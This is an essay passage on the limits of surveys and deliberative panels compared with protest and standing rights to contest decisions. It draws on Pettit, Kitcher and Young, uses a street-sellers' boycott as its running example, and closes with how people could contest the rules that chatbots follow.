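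Someone who interviews people one at a time cannot collect a view that those people have not yet formed together. This limit is inherent to surveys, and an organiser can avoid it only by turning the survey into a series of meetings.

Movements often fail at this too. In the Iranian Revolution of 1979, religious revolutionaries, secular Marxists, merchants and civil libertarians united behind Ayatollah Khomeini without much discussion of what should follow the Shah. Once in power, he and his allies destroyed the other factions. In 2012 millions of people watched a video attacking the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony, but the campaign collapsed when critics raised objections, including that Kony had left Uganda. Levine worries that movements that grow through social media have no leaders able to debate such criticism and change course. A well-run panel may reach a more considered view than a movement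 of that kind.

### Making the powerful answer

In a survey, the powerful usually ask the questions and the people whom a norm harms answer them. Protesters reverse these roles by demanding answers, and on Anderson's account respect begins with such demands. A survey organiser can promise to publish a reply to her panel's findings, and a law can hold her to it. Either would be worth having, but her duty to answer would come from the promise or the law rather than from the survey.

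A proper answer also gives reasons, and an official who simply follows the majority may not have any. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, shows why with a puzzle about voting. Suppose that a city requires street sellers to leave the market square by noon, and that a panel splits into equal thirds on three statements:

| | The rule harms the sellers | If it harms them, the city should repeal it | The city should repeal it |
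|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| Another third | No | Yes | No |
| The remaining third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each participant is consistent, but the majorities contradict one another. A seller who asks why the rule is still in force cannot get a reason that fits the panel's answers. Pettit uses this puzzle to argue against government by referendum. A committee or a parliament can notice that its decisions conflict and revise one of them, while millions of separate voters cannot. Surveys have the same problem, because strangers who answered a poll will never hear of the contradiction, whereas a panel that meets can be asked to resolve it.

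An answer to a survey also cannot stop a norm from working. If the sellers stay in the square after noon, the rule fails that day, whatever the council thinks of it, but if they only tell an interviewer that they object, the police clear the square as usual. The council might suspend the rule for a month to see what happens, which could be an excellent idea, but the interruption would then come from the council rather than the survey.

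No change to a survey's design can remove this limit. The lack of disruption matters little to a researcher who only wants evidence, because disruption is not itself evidence that a rule is wrong. But it is a serious drawback for someone who wants the rule to change, unless the people who can change it are already willing.

### Kitcher's organised listening

In *A method for moral progress*, Philip Kitcher (2022) says he hopes to make moral progress "less chancy and less bloody". According to Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he thinks that abolition and other past advances were slower than they needed to be, although the acceptance of same-sex love came unusually fast.

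Kitcher sees two obstacles to moral progress. One is exclusion, in which oppressed people complain and others ignore them. The other is false consciousness, in which oppressed people have accepted their society's view of them and do not complain. His remedy is conversation among all affected people, which is more demanding than a poll. But his argument is also the best philosophical case for surveys, because an organiser can seek out people whom others ignore and question people who have never complained.

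Kellogg's (2022) review, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists Kitcher's eleven principles for this conversation. The conversation starts from resentment, so if the street sellers resent the noon rule, the rule is problematic on its face. If the complaint is also urgent, an inquiry follows in which everyone with a stake is represented. A new rule is justified if an ideal conversation of this kind would endorse the change.

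Kitcher also has an answer to people who use a norm to avoid discussing it. Some opponents of women's suffrage said women were too delicate for politics, which also gave them an excuse to dismiss suffragists. Under his last principle, this argument sets off a second inquiry, into whether the supposed restriction on women is justified.

Kitcher recommends periodic reviews to address false consciousness. Lane objects in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* that people can rarely discover by themselves that something is morally amiss, and need other members of their community to tell them. Without a complaint, reviewers would not know where to begin. A regular survey partly answers this objection by giving people who would never start a protest a chance to complain, but it does not help if they sincerely report that they are content. For such cases, Kitcher relies on the kind of social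 experiment that John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor proposed, in which some people try the ways of life that custom denies them.

The more common objection is that the powerful will not hold the conversation. One of the commentators in Kitcher's book calls much of the history of moral progress "a history of power". Kellogg opens his review with a line from a documentary about American suffragists: "They didn't give us the vote. We took it." Kitcher regards the failure to invite the suffragists to converse as a correctable error. But the men who could have corrected it were the ones making it, and they had the least reason to think it was an error. Testini (2024), in a book review in *Argumenta*, adds that people often know what would be right and still lack the will to do it. If Tam is right about the British public and the slave trade, more listening would not have been enough in that case.

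Kellogg finds both pictures too simple. He thinks long conflicts can change what people want by changing the question they are arguing about. Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor, built a device that let patients end their own lives, and a court convicted him of homicide in 1999. Until then, people had mostly argued over whether such a death was suicide or killing. Afterwards they increasingly discussed under what conditions a doctor might help, and many places now have laws that set them. A poll taken before the trial would probably have asked people to choose between the two old positions.

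Kitcher's own example of a good start, France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, shows that listening may depend closely on contention. The convention brought together 150 people chosen by lot, who met in 2019 and 2020. President Macron set it up after months of protest by the "yellow vests", which began as a revolt against a fuel tax. He promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Once they had reported, they had no means of applying pressure comparable to the protests that had brought the convention about.

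### Young's activist and democrat

The American political theorist Iris Marion Young put the case against relying on such forums into an imaginary dialogue. Young (2014), in *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa*, the Portuguese translation of an article from 2001, has two characters who both want justice. A deliberative democrat thinks that people who disagree should exchange reasons until they find a policy that all can accept. An activist would sooner picket the meeting. (Levinson (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and Justice*, compares them to a couple from the self-help shelves, the woman "who loves too much" and the man who rejects her.)

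The activist first objects to closed meetings, such as the World Trade Organization's in Seattle in 1999, where officials were to decide on rules that would affect people all over the world. The democrat agrees that this was wrong and might well join the picket.

He then says that opening consultations to the public is not enough. Oregon consulted the public widely in the 1990s about its health programme for people on low incomes, but the participants were mostly white, middle-class and healthy. In Seattle, officials hastily arranged a meeting for campaigning organisations the day before the main one. Those who went found the agenda already settled and spent most of their time listening to speeches. The democrat advises taking part anyway and arguing for better access. So far, the two differ mainly in how hopeful they are.

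His next complaint is much harder to answer. In 1996 Congress ended the entitlement to welfare that poor American families had had for sixty years. In Young's example, a county welfare department then sets up an advisory board and invites welfare recipients and a local anti-poverty group to join. After some weeks of discussion they decline, because the board may discuss where to put the welfare offices but not how many there should be, and how to run childcare support but not who is eligible for it. The activists prefer to occupy the state's social services department and demand more money. The democrat finds this uncooperative, but Young thinks the democrat has no adequate reply unless she creates forums where people can question the institutions themselves. Most of these would have to be outside official policy-making, or even opposed to it. Drake, in *Deliberative Democracy and Systemic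 Racism*, has a similar worry about efforts to include more people in systems that are already unjust.

Even an independent forum would not satisfy the activist, because its members would bring the assumptions of their society with them. He says that Americans argue about who is to blame for poverty, but nearly all of them treat it as a problem of preparing individuals for jobs. People can agree freely and sincerely on a view that unequal power has shaped. Kitcher would call for a review of such views. The activist has more faith in songs, mockery and noisy street theatre, which can make people notice an assumption that nobody had raised in argument.

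These complaints apply even more strongly to surveys than to meetings. A welfare recipient on the advisory board could at least say that the agenda was absurd, and the minutes might record the objection, whereas someone answering a questionnaire about where offices should go can only choose a location.

But anyone can make these complaints, and a person who has a reason to distrust every forum can dismiss any result he dislikes. A segregationist in 1957 could have said that judges decided behind closed doors, that people like him had no voice among them, that they had ruled out the alternatives he wanted, and that an elite ideology had captured the whole discussion. Young stipulates that the activist in her dialogue cares about justice and rejects violence against people, so she never has to deal with an activist who is wrong.

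Young thinks that democracies need both kinds of politics, although people can rarely practise them at the same time. *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation* (Drake, 2007) quotes her recommendation that we "affirm them both while recognizing the tension between them".

This gives a group that has just received an invitation very little guidance. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, offers guidance modelled on the ethics of civil disobedience. He argues that people who believe in deliberation should tolerate considerable imperfection in it. They should assume that their opponents will argue in good faith until shown otherwise, and turn to pressure only when reasonable efforts at persuasion have failed. The pressure should then match the offence. If poor people are missing from a meeting because they could not spare the time, an activist should help them attend.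 If officials refuse to consider certain proposals, she may seek press coverage or gather a crowd. If the powerful reject discussion altogether, she may use any tactic that is otherwise permissible.

This advice is sensible, but the people a norm harms go on suffering while they exhaust their other options, and their opponents can prolong that stage by agreeing to more meetings.

### When the people most affected refuse to take part

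The market square makes a good test of these views. Suppose the city invites 1,000 residents to a panel on the noon rule, and 60 of them are street sellers. Fifty of the sellers jointly refuse, explaining that the panel is allowed to suggest one o'clock instead of noon but not to discuss whether the police should be clearing the square at all. The other 950 residents answer, and 855 of them, or 90 per cent, are content with the rule.

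A statistician might begin by treating the refusals as missing data. The share of invited people who are content then lies between 85.5 per cent, if none of the 50 absent sellers is content, and 90.5 per cent, if all of them are. Because the headline figure hardly changes across that range, the organiser may feel that she can safely publish it.

The figures for the sellers are very different. Suppose six of the ten who took part are content. The share of all 60 who are content could then be anywhere from 10 per cent (6 of 60) to 93 per cent (56 of 60). Organisers often weight the answers of those who took part to stand in for those who did not, which would give 60 per cent here. But the sellers who accepted the panel's terms may be the ones who mind the rule least. The panel therefore provides very little evidence about the people who have to leave the square, although it provides a lot about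 those who never do.

The refusal is also evidence. When fifty people in the same trade refuse on the same day for a stated reason, they are plainly objecting to something, and if the panel pays a fee, they are giving up money to do it. A single person who does not reply may just be busy. The group's refusal does not show that the rule is wrong, because people who profit from a norm can also boycott a panel in the hope of weakening the authority of its findings. An observer still has to examine their burdens and factual claims, just as she would if they had marched. Nor does the refusal show that the sellers dislike democracy. Levine and Nierras took up the subject in *Activists' Views of Deliberation* because activists sincerely committed to democracy also resist organised deliberation.

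Kitcher could not accept the 90 per cent as an endorsement of the rule, because his method requires that everyone with a stake be represented. But he asks what an ideal conversation would conclude, so an impatient organiser might imagine what the sellers would have said and proceed without them. Throwing out any result that lacks one group's participation, on the other hand, would let every group veto a panel by staying at home. Young's democrat would tell the sellers to attend the panel and object to its agenda there. Her activist would point out that with 60 of the 1,000 seats they would lose any vote, and that their attendance would make the result look fair.

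The organiser can test which of them is right by changing the terms and asking again. If the sellers come once she puts repeal on the agenda and promises a public reply, the original panel's question was too narrow. If they still stay away, she should find out whether they fear the police, or whether an earlier panel consulted them and changed nothing, before she decides that they are avoiding scrutiny.

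The refusal is therefore the panel's most important result, though it is evidence about the panel rather than the rule. It shows that the panel cannot yet settle the matter, and it shows whom the organiser should speak to next. She should report it in the same sentence as the 90 per cent figure, which is still useful because it shows how little support the sellers could expect from a citywide vote.

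### Opening the agenda and reviewing after protest

An open agenda would probably have brought the sellers in, and it is easy to provide. Participants could add questions, and the organiser could publish the ones she rejected along with her reasons. But the city could still ignore what participants said.

A stronger arrangement would require the city to review the rule if enough sellers stopped work, signed a petition or boycotted the panel. Contention and surveys would then make up for each other's weaknesses. Protesters would decide when the rule needed review, and a survey would show whether quieter people shared the complaint, including sellers too frightened to strike. The sellers' opponents could also trigger a review. That seems tolerable, because a review would not commit the city to granting their demands, and both sides could have their claims checked.

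A fixed signature threshold can be too high for a small group. The British Parliament considers a petition for debate once it has 100,000 signatures, which a group of 60,000 people cannot reach without outside help. A proportional threshold, such as a third of all street sellers, would suit such a group better. Somebody would then have to count the street sellers and decide whether to include those without a licence, and the city should not decide that alone.

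### Standing rights to contest decisions

Pettit would go further and make the right to object permanent. He thinks democracy has two dimensions. People act together through elections as the author of the laws, so that good proposals do not go unnoticed. They also act separately through contestation as editors, who can stop a bad law by challenging it on the ground that it serves a faction and cannot be justified by reasons the whole community recognises. A panel mostly helps with the author's work, because it collects proposals and shows how much support they have, so even 90 per cent support on a panel is not much of a check on a self-serving majority.

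The editors can use courts, tribunals, ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against public bodies) and a parliamentary opposition. Pettit also includes campaigns, street demonstrations and civil disobedience, and suggests that movements may represent people in this role better than elected politicians do. Constitutional limits on government make some challenges unnecessary by forbidding in advance the decisions that people would be surest to challenge.

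Pettit argues that citizens who can contest decisions have some control even over the ones they don't contest, just as a newspaper editor influences even the articles she doesn't change. Writers censor themselves because they expect her to object, and she shares responsibility for any article she lets through, since she could have stopped it.

Where people cannot safely complain, their silence is weak evidence that they can tolerate a rule. If a seller can challenge the noon rule before an independent tribunal, cheaply and without fear of the police, her silence and her polite answer to a questionnaire are better evidence that she can tolerate it. A standing right to contest rules would therefore make surveys easier to interpret, even if few people used the right.

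Pettit lists three conditions that a society must meet before people can contest decisions by argument. It needs a stock of reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, a government that is open about what it does and why, and enough trust between groups for them to accept some forum as impartial. These conditions fail where the bias of power is worst. Southern courts would not hear Black witnesses against white defendants, so they were of no use to an enslaved person with a complaint. People who have no right to contest decisions by argument may have to use contention to win it.

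Even good tribunals depend on some pressure from outside. Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh's study of Victorian Britain, where the state came to regulate factories, emigrant ships and the treatment of children. In MacDonagh's account, somebody would publicise an abuse, the public would be outraged, and the government would act because it feared seeming unresponsive. He did not think the election of reformers explained these changes.

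Rights of appeal also work better against laws than against customs. The sellers can challenge a city ordinance, but no tribunal hears complaints about the expectation that a daughter will give up her job to nurse her parents. Women have changed such expectations largely by refusing to meet them.

Some AI researchers have reached a position close to Pettit's by a different route. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that people would agree on one set of values even if they could talk forever under ideal conditions. They warn that AI systems built on the assumption of such agreement will provoke resistance. In their view, courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise hold societies together, rather than agreement among their members. They want AI systems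 to follow the norms of the setting they are used in, communities to adapt the systems to their own needs, and several bodies to share authority over the systems.

For a panel that helps write a chatbot's rules, this would mean letting people reopen what it settles. The moral graph method already leaves conflicts over power to other procedures, and a standing right to contest the rules could be one of them. Letting each community adapt its own system would not be enough, since the people a norm harms usually live in the same community as those who enforce it. They would need a way to appeal to someone outside it.

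The right would also have to extend beyond the chatbot's users. If an employer rejects a man because of a chatbot's summary of his application, he has a stake in the chatbot's rules even if he has never used one. He would need to know that a chatbot was involved, get the reasons for the rule it followed, and be able to take his objection to someone the developer does not control. Many people in his position would never learn that there was anything to appeal, so someone would still have to ask them how they had fared.
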